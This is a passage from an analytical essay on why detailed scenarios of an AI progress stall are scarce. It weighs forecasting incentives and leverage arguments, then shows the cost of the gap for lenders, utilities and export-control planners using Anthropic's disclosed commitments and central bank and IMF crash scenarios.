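
The result changes if a correct forecast is worth less in a stalled world, perhaps because fewer people still care about AI. If the reward halves, the first stall scenario is worth only 0.05, so the tenth writer does better to write another scenario without a stall.

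| Writers already on rapid progress | Value of one more rapid scenario | Value of the first stall scenario | The same, if a stall halves the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 14 | 0.047 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With nine writers in the crowd, a stall scenario becomes the worse choice only if its reward shrinks by more than 30%. Even if the reward halves, somebody should write about a stall once there are 14 scenarios of rapid progress. A smaller reward can explain why stall scenarios are scarce, but it would have to be very small to explain why a crowded field has none.

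Laster and colleagues tested their model on 20 years of American growth forecasts from the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, tended to stray furthest from the average forecast. Those at banks and industrial companies stayed closest to it. Straying usually made forecasts worse, since the average beat all but one of the 38 firms that took part most often. But a win could be valuable. When Laurence Meyer was nominated to the board of the Federal Reserve in 1996, newspapers mentioned that his firm had twice produced the newsletter's best forecast. The handbook chapter *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2015) treats the outsized attention given to the best forecaster as a reason to exaggerate.

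*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares forecasters in a contest with forecasters who want to be thought well informed. Suppose everyone expects some AI milestone in 2030, but one forecaster has private evidence for 2036 that deserves equal weight. Her honest forecast is 2033. In a winner-take-all contest, she should choose a later date, because she would share the prize with fewer rivals if she won. Concern for reputation can have the opposite effect, moving her forecast closer to 2030.

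If she cares about her reputation and her audience takes forecasts at face value, she should forecast an earlier date than her best guess, 2033. Well-informed people tend to have evidence that turns out to be close to the truth, so she does best to pretend that her evidence pointed to 2033. Averaging that with 2030 gives a forecast between 2031 and 2032. An audience that knows she does this will stop taking her forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts then become less precise instead of leaning towards the consensus.

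The cited studies of professional forecasters fit the contest explanation better. AI scenario writers could differ, because funders often judge them by reputation. The Manifund appeal advertised Kokotajlo's successful predictions from 2021 and Lifland's first place on a forecasting leaderboard. Someone hoping for a career in the field might reasonably worry that a long stall scenario would look naive.

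Which forecasts stand out also depends on the audience. A stall scenario is unusual among AI forecasters, but *AI 2027* was the bold forecast among economists and civil servants, so competing for their attention would have encouraged Kokotajlo's team to write it.

A scenario writer gets much of the reward on publication, whereas both models assume that it comes after the outcome is known. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within a few weeks, and the big grants arrived within months, long before anyone could tell whether the scenario was right. Readers and donors who respond that early are rewarding a scenario because it seems plausible, important or interesting now. A stall scenario would then have no advantage from being the only one to come true.

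### Whether a stall would pay less

Donors who own shares in AI companies would have less to give after a stall. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price when the company floated in November 2026. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at its debut valuation of $1.5 trillion. Both promises are of shares rather than fixed sums, so if a stall halved the share price, the co-founders' pledge would shrink to $56 billion.

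This windfall can't have caused the scarcity so far, because every scenario discussed here came out before it, but it could affect what people write next. Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects that the IPO has enriched many effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. If the new donors also have similar expectations about AI, they could unintentionally narrow the range of scenarios.

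Some donors invested in AI much earlier. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main backer, took part. Jonas Vollmer, the AI Futures Project's chief operating officer, helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund and charitable foundation. All of them could have had less money to give if AI had stalled.

The record doesn't show that this exposure influences what they fund. Open Philanthropy paid for its challenges to the view that AI will be rapid and dangerous two years after Moskovitz had invested. The AI Futures Project recommends that governments hold back the most advanced AI for about a decade, which anyone mainly concerned with the price of AI shares would be unlikely to support. Nanda mentions on Manifund that Kokotajlo tried to give up a large amount of money when he left OpenAI. Donors with a lot of AI shares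 also have a selfish reason to commission a stall scenario, since it would help them plan for a future in which they could afford to give much less.

Investors who had bet against AI companies would make money from a stall, and some might pay for good research beforehand. On a smaller scale, the AI Futures Project will owe Diego Basch $100 if no AI reaches its "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. It received so many similar offers that it asked for bets on something else. A bet like this rewards a sceptic for being right without requiring a written scenario, which may be one reason sceptics don't write one.

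Attention to AI might not shrink during a stall. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people, so bad news about AI can draw readers to its critics. Similarly, the people who foresaw the mortgage crisis became famous during the crash, when their subject mattered most. A sudden AI stall with a market crash would probably reward whoever had described it, but a slow one, in which the public gradually lost interest, might not.

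The smaller audience for stall scenarios doesn't show that readers dislike them, because none has had the advantages *AI 2027* had. One interview about *AI 2027* had 166,000 views in its first weeks, but the scenario also had a professional website, a popular blogger to improve the prose and a well-known former OpenAI employee to promote it.

In February 2026 a different kind of scenario went viral, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" by Citrini Research, a small investment research firm. In it, very capable AI agents replace huge numbers of office workers and consumer spending collapses. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's fall in share prices might be the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction. Within days Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal, which Fortune covered in *Citadel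 Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

In Citrini's scenario, the crisis happens because AI works too well, so the scenario's success is one more example of attention going to rapid progress. But much of its appeal to Wall Street must have come from the crash, and a stall could cause a crash too. Bloomberg reported that investors had already sold shares the previous year over fears of an AI bubble. They would have an obvious interest in a stall scenario that specified which companies ran out of money and when.

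## The argument that futures with less influence deserve less planning

A funder might accept that a stall is quite possible but turn down a stall scenario because it thinks planning for one would achieve too little. That is a better reason than a preference for drama. People who work on AI safety have argued about this for more than a decade, usually to decide on careers and research projects, and some have given numerical estimates.

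### Probability times difference

If a future has probability p, and an extra month of planning would improve it by an amount d if it happened, the expected value of that month is p × d. People in AI safety call d "leverage". The month is better spent on a future with a 10% chance and a leverage of 6 than on one with a 50% chance and a leverage of 1, because the expected value is 0.6 rather than 0.5.

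How much leverage people have over a future is different from how bad that future is. Planning makes no difference if everyone will die whatever anyone does, or if everything will turn out well regardless.

Scott Alexander came close to setting d at zero for a whole class of futures. He wrote in *Introducing Plan A* that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, then he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters one way or the other". He was trying to persuade people who want faster progress that his cautious future would still be faster than the one they imagine. This is the leverage argument in its purest form, though it would be unfair to treat a passing remark as a theory of planning.

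Readers on Astral Codex Ten objected to the sentence. One pointed out that if AI is only going to be useful, slowing it down would delay the benefits, "making the world worse for no reason". Another quoted Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that keeping powerful AI in few hands might help to contain a superintelligence but would make an ordinary technology more dangerous by concentrating the market. Spreading AI widely has the opposite effects.

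So d can be negative. A policy designed for rapid progress also has consequences in a stall, and somebody has to work out what they are. One defender of Alexander's position thought they would be small, just a few more years of problems that society already tolerates, compared with a much higher risk of extinction if nobody slows down. That may well be the right way to weigh them, but another reader replied that it assumes the enforcement itself does no harm. A detailed stall scenario would be a good way to check that assumption.

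### How the argument developed

The argument dates from 2015, when most people who worried about AI expected it to take many decades. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that they might be neglecting the chance that AI would come soon. He compared "soon", meaning within 20 years, with "later", meaning 20 to 70 years away.

His first model multiplies three ratios:

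value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (r_later ÷ r_soon)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total effort everyone will have put in by the time a solution is needed. The relevance term comes from *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014), which uses the word "nearsightedness" for the problem that people see less clearly what will be useful in the distant future.

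The r ratio is inverted because of diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it. Under this assumption, going from 10 to 20 researchers is as useful as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra researcher is worth a hundred times as much in the small group as in the large one.

He asked a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. In this model, preparing for AI that arrives soon was therefore about three times as valuable as preparing for AI that arrives later, although it was less than a quarter as likely to be needed. In a second model, where today's work attracts more people and so keeps growing, preparing for later AI was about one and a half times as valuable instead. Estimates of the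 ratio of total effort alone ran from 1.4 to 30, which gives results from about 0.5 to 10 in the first model.

Cotton-Barratt concluded from this that neither kind of work beat the other by several orders of magnitude, so people should have a portfolio of both. He left out the possibility that AI would not arrive within 70 years, because he thought current work was "likely less important" in that case. This simplification was reasonable for his question, but it excluded the longest stalls before the calculation started.

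In November 2020, as his timelines were getting shorter, Kokotajlo raised the same problem on the Effective Altruism Forum in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* (kokotajlod, 2020). He asked whether anything besides probability should make him favour plans for an early or a late arrival, and suggested that early arrival might be more neglected.

According to one answer to *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* on LessWrong, safety work is probably neglected if AI comes very soon, less neglected if it takes somewhat longer, and neglected again if it takes very long, because by then there will have been an AI winter and people will have stopped thinking about the subject. Neglectedness would then be U-shaped, with a long stall on the right-hand side. People who cite neglectedness as a reason to concentrate on early arrival usually mention only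 the left-hand side.

Opinion has also changed since Cotton-Barratt wrote. He thought it was hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on a scenario when the work would probably look like a waste of time afterwards. Among AI safety researchers, that now fairly describes work on a stall, so this part of his argument, which once favoured planning for early arrival, now partly favours planning for a stall.

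### Why early arrival might offer more leverage

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, thinks most people in the field should still concentrate on scenarios where AI arrives early. In a long comment on Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, he argued that, besides neglectedness, it is easier to aim work at a world that hasn't changed much, that an early arrival is more dangerous, and that people think better about problems that feel close and concrete. He also expects work on short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer, and thinks that in practice work on long timelines would be less useful if AI arrives early.

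The point about aim holds for late arrival in general. If AI transforms the world in 2028, it will probably come from a company that already exists and use methods that researchers already know, but nobody can say this about 2045. A stall is an unusual kind of late future, though, because the frontier systems stay much as they are in its early years. A writer describing 2030 in a stall has to guess at the economy and the politics but can look up what the AI can do, while in a boom all three are guesses. Unpredictability counts against a stall scenario mainly at the end, when something nobody has thought of yet may restart progress.

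Danger is a less reliable guide to leverage than it first appears, because it can be a reason to focus on either fast or slow AI development. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney argues that someone who thinks AI will probably be safe should worry most about the cases where it comes unusually fast, since most of the remaining risk is there. Someone who thinks it will probably be fatal should "play to their outs", like a card player who can win only if a particular card turns up and so plays as if it will. They should focus on the cases where AI takes a long time, since in their view those are most of the futures in which people survive.

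In the logistic model that Delaney alludes to, a push of a given size reduces a risk r by an amount proportional to r × (1 − r), which is largest when r is 50%. The push therefore does more good in whichever scenario has a risk closer to 50%. Suppose the risk of disaster is 30% if AI comes early and 5% if it comes after a long stall. The products are 0.21 and 0.0475, so the same push does over four times as much good in the early case. If the risks are instead 90% and 50%, the products are 0.09 and 0.25, and the push does nearly three times as much good after the stall. People who think that AI built soon would almost certainly kill everyone ought to be very interested in stall scenarios, because a stall would be their best chance to reduce the risk.

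The remaining reason is that it's easier to switch from an early date to a later one than the reverse. A person who prepares for 2028 and finds in 2029 that nothing has happened can make a new plan, but a person who prepared for 2040 can't go back if it happens sooner. This seems to be the best of the four reasons, and it applies to scenarios as well as careers, because people will have time to write about a stall if progress stops. Delaney notes one exception, which is work that takes years and can't be rushed at the end, such as building a movement.

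### Levin's calculation

*Timelines to what?*, Levin's June 2026 article in Multiplier, the newsletter of the funder Coefficient Giving, is the fullest recent attempt to put numbers on leverage. Levin thinks people should ask when the most important decisions about AI will happen, instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. Some of those decisions come before AI transforms the world and some come after.

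He borrowed his figures for this from Greenblatt, who gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Greenblatt estimates that important decisions will come later, with 15% of their importance falling before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after 2036.

Levin then multiplied each share by an estimate of leverage. He gave work aimed at the years before 2029 a weight of three and work aimed at the years after 2036 a weight of one third. This gives 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, which total 103.3. Dividing each by the total produces what he calls the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

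| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of decisions | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Levin's multipliers | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Share after adjustment | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| Share with multipliers of 1.5, 1, 1 and 2/3 | 24% | 27% | 21% | 28% |
| Share with multipliers of 3, 1, 1 and 1 | 35% | 19% | 15% | 31% |

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the multipliers, which turn the most important period into the least important one. They come from an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. Levin adapted the median answers to a slightly different question, and admits that they may be "totally wrong". He thinks the arguments for larger multipliers are about as good as those for smaller ones.

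Smaller adjustments change the answer. If early work counts one and a half times as much and late work two-thirds as much, the last period has the largest share, at 28%. Keeping the bonus for early work but dropping the penalty for late work raises that share to 31%. Someone could accept either set of weights and disagree with Levin only about a survey question.

Levin's example is a person deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. In a simple calculation that ignores later years, the degree wins by 63 (1.4 × 45) to 60 on importance alone, but going straight to work wins by 90 to 63 once his multipliers are applied. The example suits his argument because a student has to choose between the two, whereas a community of hundreds of people doesn't. Levin isn't sure that the AI safety field's present mix of work is far from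 what his numbers imply.

The 13% doesn't measure how much effort a stall deserves, either, because Levin sorted the future by date. The years after 2036 include decisions about how to use superintelligence if it arrived long before, as well as worlds in which AI improved steadily but slowly. And a stall that began in 2027 would affect decisions in every period. The table does show that even someone who expects AI to move very fast, and who discounts later work heavily, still gives the last period a share well above zero. To push that share below 5%, Levin would have to cut the period's multiplier to less than an eighth, which would make early work about 25 times as valuable as late work.

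### What there would be to save

Leverage depends on how good the future will be if someone succeeds in reducing a risk, as well as on how far they can reduce it. This is the main point of Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill. If the same work would cut the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point in either of two futures, it is worth more in the one that would be better if a takeover were avoided.

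Taylor and MacAskill compared 2027, 2035 and 2045 as dates for the full automation of AI research. For each date, they each made their own estimate of the chance of a nearly ideal future, assuming AI doesn't take over. They broke this chance into four steps, each conditional on the steps before it.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
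| Avoiding other global catastrophes | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Having people with good enough values in power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

(Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16. The order stays the same.)

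"Extreme concentration" means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. In 2027 Taylor worries mostly about a coup in the United States, because progress would be so sudden that one company or government could get far ahead. By 2045 she worries mostly about China, which she thinks would then have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, up from 10% in 2027. The other catastrophes, chiefly wars and engineered pandemics, barely affect the result. The last row of steps covers problems such as locking in the wrong values too early or failing to strike good bargains between people who want different things.

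MacAskill's totals are much lower because he doubts that the people in charge will have good enough values. He gives some weight to the demanding view that only people with broadly utilitarian sympathies would qualify. Readers who reject that view can ignore the size of his numbers and look at the pattern.

Taylor and MacAskill both assign the highest value to the middle arrival date, 2035. On Taylor's figures, a 2035 arrival is worth about 29% more than a 2027 arrival (0.27 against 0.21), so a person should aim at 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more there. MacAskill's threshold is 54%. Taylor would prefer work aimed at 2045 to work aimed at 2027 only if it reduced risk by about 50% more, while MacAskill values the two almost equally. These differences are much smaller than Levin's multipliers, which imply that the earliest work has nine times the leverage of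 the latest. If nine is right, nearly all of that advantage must come from neglectedness and tractability.

Taylor and MacAskill's advice depends on the resource. Experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once should probably focus on an early arrival, when talent will be scarce. Funders should look more towards 2035, since nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, and a slower transition might let them pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research and that people can still control. The community Taylor and MacAskill have in mind has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and at those rates it would have two to six times its 2027 resources by 2035.

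A stall could undermine that advice for donors whose savings are in AI shares. Taylor and MacAskill themselves say that a longer wait makes an AI winter more likely, along with a crash in the value of today's leading companies.

They also separate work on preventing takeover from work on making the future better if there is no takeover. The second kind helps only if people survive. If the risk of takeover were, say, 40% with an early arrival and 10% with a late one, the same improvement would have 60% of its full value in expectation in the early case and 90% in the late one, so they tentatively suggest aiming such work at 2045. Greenblatt said this was the counterargument he had most sympathy with, though he wasn't convinced that it was right or that so much work should go into improving the future.

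Taylor and MacAskill describe several of their numbers as "illegible guesses", and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the best future in 2027. They initially thought that later was better, until they considered China. Their conceptual point still holds despite this uncertainty, as does the title's claim, which is only that the advantage of short timelines isn't obvious.

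None of their three futures is a stall, though the one for 2035 may include a "brief AI winter". It gets half a sentence.

### Room for more than one bet

Toby Ord accepts most of the case for early arrival but thinks the field may be giving it too much weight. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, he distinguished hedging against early AI from betting on it. Hedging means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability warrants, because society is least prepared for it, while betting means acting as if it were going to happen. Ord wants governments to hedge far more than they do, but suspects people who already work on AI safety have started to bet.

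Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years from first plan to effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving before then, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have without that risk. That's a small loss if the book is much better than the alternatives. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, and he now considers it one of the best things he has done. He concedes that neglectedness is a separate advantage of work done now, and sometimes a bigger one.

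He repeated the point in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2026. A five-year project might lose half its expected value to the chance that AI does the same work first, and still be the right choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. He wants somebody to be working on each plausible timeframe, but he doesn't want every individual to hedge. He thinks people who can do something useful immediately should carry on, and people with a rare chance to build an institution should take it.

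Delaney counted four reasons to act on shorter timelines and five to act on longer ones. The reasons for longer timelines included that many people in the field are young and will have more influence later, and that the Trump administration may be unusually hard to persuade. He judged the reasons for shorter timelines slightly stronger, and suggested aiming at "30th percentile timelines", the date by which someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived.

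The adjustment is small. On the forecast that Levin took from Greenblatt, the 30th percentile falls around March 2029, only two years before the median, if the probability rises evenly between the forecast's two dates. Planning for a single target date also leaves out all later dates. Delaney recognizes this and says that in theory people should weigh the effects of their actions across all timelines. One of his readers proposed a table that roughly rates the leverage of each kind of work for each arrival date, to show where the gaps are.

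### From less planning to almost none

Nobody in this debate recommends ignoring late arrival. Cotton-Barratt wanted a portfolio, Levin still gives the last period 13%, Delaney moves the target by a couple of years, and Greenblatt says that "most people" should focus on short timelines, which implies that some need not. The argument can therefore justify writing fewer stall scenarios than rapid ones, but it may not justify having almost no detailed ones.

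This argument may not even be why detailed stall scenarios are rare. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo have both thought about leverage and write scenarios, but neither seems to have given leverage as a reason for leaving out a stall. The AI Futures Project's interest in a longer-timelines ending for *AI 2027* also suggests it saw some use in writing about a slower future.

In one respect, a stall has a weaker claim to planning than the calculations suggest, because it is only one of the ways AI could arrive late. If, for illustration, a stall deserved a quarter of Levin's 13%, its share would be about 3%. Very few scenarios are as long as *AI 2027*, so 3% of them would be less than one scenario.

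But this treats scenarios as if they had a budget of their own, when they are a small part of all the planning that people do about AI. Three percent of the money for all that planning would pay for a lot of scenario writing. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund alone, 3% of what it expected to give away in 2026 is between $600,000 and $1.2 million. The leverage argument developed around choices like a career, where a mistake wastes a decade, but a scenario costs little compared with a research programme, which may need laboratories, computing power and staff for many years.

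Diminishing returns also strengthen the case for writing about a stall. The formula p × d applies to the next piece of work, and d falls as other people cover the same ground. Cotton-Barratt's assumption about doubling implies, roughly, that the tenth scenario about a future is worth a tenth as much as the first. Levin's figures are 44% for the years before 2029 and 13% for the years after 2036, so the first scenario about the late period is worth 13 and the fourth about the early period is worth 11. If a stall gets only the 3%, the first stall scenario becomes worth more than the next early one at about the fourteenth.

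With the smaller multipliers, where the shares are 24% and 28%, a stall scenario that gets a quarter of the late share is worth more than the fourth scenario of rapid progress. This count is crude, and a tenth scenario of rapid progress could be excellent if it covered something new, such as a plan that a government might adopt. Still, anyone writing a tenth should have a reason to think it is worth more than the first scenario of another kind.

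The best reply to all of this is to wait. If a stall begins, the AI Futures Project or anyone else can write about it then, with the advantage of knowing how it started. If it never begins, they have saved themselves the trouble. Suppose a scenario costs C and a stall has probability p. Writing it now costs C for certain, while waiting costs C only if the stall happens. Writing it now is worth it if

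p × (extra benefit of having it ready) > (1 − p) × C

With a 10% chance of a stall and a cost of $1 million, the extra benefit has to be more than $9 million. That is hard to justify for a scenario about the fourth year of a stall, which people could write in the first year. It is much easier to justify for a scenario about the beginning, because knowing what a stall looks like from inside is mostly useful before everyone agrees that it has started. Taylor and MacAskill argue more generally that people can't put off all long-timelines work without losing something.

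Reputation is one of the things AI safety groups could lose in a stall. *What happens if we have another AI winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what the community would do if 2030 came with a significant slowdown and no AGI. It suggests that after a crash, people who had warned loudly about AI could look like alarmists who fell for a bubble, and that new policies would become harder to pass as the urgency faded. Ord has the same worry, and advises people to be less willing to say things that would discredit them in a slower world. This advice works only if people follow it before a stall, so this kind of influence over a stall exists only now.

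Another post on that forum, *Preparing despite uncertainty*, takes a list of "grand challenges" that others had drawn up for an intelligence explosion and considers what happens to them if AGI doesn't arrive until after 2030. It argues that today's AI is already creating some of the pressures on the list. If so, d in a stall isn't close to zero, even for people mainly concerned with superintelligence.

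### Whose influence

Each of these calculations covers the influence of one particular group. Levin writes for people who want to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and Taylor and MacAskill write for those who care about the very long run. Other planners have different stakes, and they can have more influence in the futures where these groups have less.

An engineer who plans an electricity grid, unlike a donor who aims to prevent human extinction, has more reason to plan for an AI stall than for superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, the accuracy of the engineer's demand forecast for 2035 will hardly matter. If data centres stop expanding in 2028, it will matter a great deal, because power lines last for decades and somebody has to pay for them. The engineer could therefore apply Alexander's sentence to the opposite future.

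The figures below are invented. Both planners agree on the probabilities and differ only in their leverage.

| | Rapid progress | Gradual progress | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Donor's leverage | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Donor's share of planning | 69% | 29% | 2% |
| Grid planner's leverage | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Grid planner's share of planning | 20% | 50% | 30% |

The donor is right to spend little on planning for a stall, and the grid planner is right to spend a lot. This difference is a problem only if the donor's circle writes nearly all the detailed scenarios and everyone else relies on them, which is roughly what has happened with the longest ones. A bank or an energy ministry that reads *AI 2027* gets a thorough account of the future that matters most to the donor's circle.

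## Decisions that lack a worked-out stall scenario

The grid planner is one of many people who must make decisions before anyone knows whether AI will stall. Lenders finance data centres for more than ten years at a time, governments choose who can buy advanced chips, and regulators write rules for AI systems that don't exist yet. A detailed stall scenario would help some of them more than others. It would add least about a financial crash, which central banks and the IMF have already studied with some care.

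### Data centres and the debt behind them

AI companies make spending commitments years before they know how much computing power they will need. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Its revenue for the previous quarter was $17 billion. The commitments total excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). An amended filing on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due within a year of September and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

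If a stall held Anthropic's revenue at $17 billion a quarter, the company would take in $289 billion by the end of 2030. That is about $163 billion less than its commitments, before salaries. In September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, not counting what it later raised in its IPO, so it could probably keep operating for several years.

But Anthropic's revenue might keep growing during a stall. An average of $26.6 billion a quarter would cover the commitments, and revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. Anthropic could reach that level fairly soon if businesses kept adopting existing models, though it might never get there if rivals caught up and started a price war. Price cuts and discounts already took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters.

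Anthropic's suppliers also want to know which of these to expect, because their contracts expose them to different losses. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in AI commitments depends on conditions or comes with termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's prospectus described a plan to spend at least $518 billion with six partners, largely through deals that Anthropic can't cancel.

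SpaceX is in a weaker position. Anthropic has agreed to pay it nearly $45 billion over three years for computing, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The payments are $1.25 billion a month, so SpaceX can count on less than $4 billion at any time. Other companies carry risk indirectly. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it.

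Central banks have asked what would happen to everyone else if bets like these went wrong. Bank of England staff examined a fall in AI share prices in *All chips in!* (October 2025). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) includes a fuller scenario in which investors decide that AI will be less productive and less profitable than they had hoped. American share prices fall by 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest that companies pay on their debt rises by 3.5 percentage points. British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points, about half of it because of more expensive credit. British banks have already passed stress tests that were at least as severe.

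The Bank is more worried about the future because AI companies are borrowing much more. In December 2025, analysts expected the five largest AI-focused technology companies to invest less than $600 billion in 2028. By the following summer, they expected over $1 trillion. Those companies accounted for 3% of outstanding investment-grade dollar debt near the start of roughly the same period, and for more than 15% of new issues near its end. A crash in 2028 could therefore do more damage than the one the Bank modelled.

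The IMF has modelled a crash for the whole world. It expects global growth of 3.1% in 2026, with AI investment offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East (Lawder, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026). In January it cited a scenario in which a moderate fall in AI share prices and tighter credit reduce global growth by 0.4% (IMF, *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom*, 2026). By October it had a harsher scenario, in which investors lose faith in AI, American investment drops, Asian exports suffer and growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower (凤凰网, *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局*, 2026, a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage). 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026) uses a different measure: world GDP would be 1.1% lower by 2028 and American output 1.8% lower.

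The IMF stressed that this was not a forecast. Its staff have also tried less formal methods. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi et al., 2026) is a note on the lessons of a scenario-planning exercise.

A crash can happen without a stall, though, as the IMF's April warning about AI profits showed, and if revenue holds up, a stall need not cause one. The Bank's scenario begins with investors changing their minds and doesn't depend on what has happened to the technology. That is enough for a supervisor checking whether banks would survive, but not for a data centre owner deciding whether to replace chips in 2030.

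A stall could hurt or help the value of that data centre. The Bank warns that a frontier data centre can quickly become outdated if it can't house the latest chips, which would leave lenders with poor collateral on loans that often last more than ten years. In a stall, chip companies might keep improving their products, and the data centre would become outdated as fast as before and have fewer customers. Or they might lose so many orders that they cut research, in which case five-year-old chips would stay competitive and the building would hold its value for longer. A detailed scenario would have to specify one of these outcomes, and a lender could then work out its effect on a loan.

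### A power plant with one big customer

Invented numbers show how much such details can matter. A utility is considering a power plant that costs 100 and will be worth 160 if AI demand grows. If p is the chance of a stall and v is what the plant is worth in one, building pays on average when

(1 − p) × 160 + p × v > 100

The two sides are equal when p = 60 ÷ (160 − v).

| What happens in the stall | Value of the plant | Chance of a stall at which building breaks even |
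|---|---|---|
| The data centre closes and nobody else can use the power | 0 | 37.5% |
| The data centre closes and the utility sells the power cheaply elsewhere | 40 | 50% |
| The data centre stays open and runs existing models | 80 | 75% |

If the utility thinks there is a 45% chance of a stall, it should build in the second and third cases but not in the first. Besides the odds of a stall, the utility needs to know whether the data centre would close, whether factories or homes could use the power, and whether there are enough lines to carry it to them.

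The length of the stall matters as much. Suppose the plant earns nothing during a stall and costs 5 a year to maintain, but is worth the full 160 when demand returns. With a discount rate of 8%, a five-year stall leaves it worth about 89 today, and building breaks even at an 84% chance of a stall. A twelve-year stall leaves it worth about 26, and the break-even chance falls to 45%. A scenario that covers only the first six months of a stall leaves out how long it lasts, which is what the utility most needs to know.

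The utility could also build the plant in two stages. Suppose each half costs 55 when built separately, for a total of 110, and half a plant is worth 20 in a stall. Building in stages then makes a profit of 50 if demand grows and a loss of 35 if it doesn't, while building the full plant at once makes a profit of 60 or a loss of 60. Staging is better once the chance of a stall is above about 29%. This ignores any income lost to the delay, but it shows why a planner who thinks a stall is fairly unlikely might still pay for flexibility.

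Real utilities face versions of this choice now. Cape Fear Advisors' list of Anthropic's obligations includes a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts of capacity at a site in Kentucky, for delivery in 2027 and 2028. A grid company can learn from that contract who pays if the tenant leaves, but it would need something more like a stall scenario to work out how many tenants would leave in the same year and whether they would all be in the same region.

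### Export controls after rivals catch up

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to keep American AI ahead. The government has to keep deciding how strict to be, and so do allies whose companies make chips or chipmaking machines. While the frontier is moving, a lead of a few months persists because the leader has something better by the time the follower has copied its earlier work. If progress stalled, the follower could catch up.

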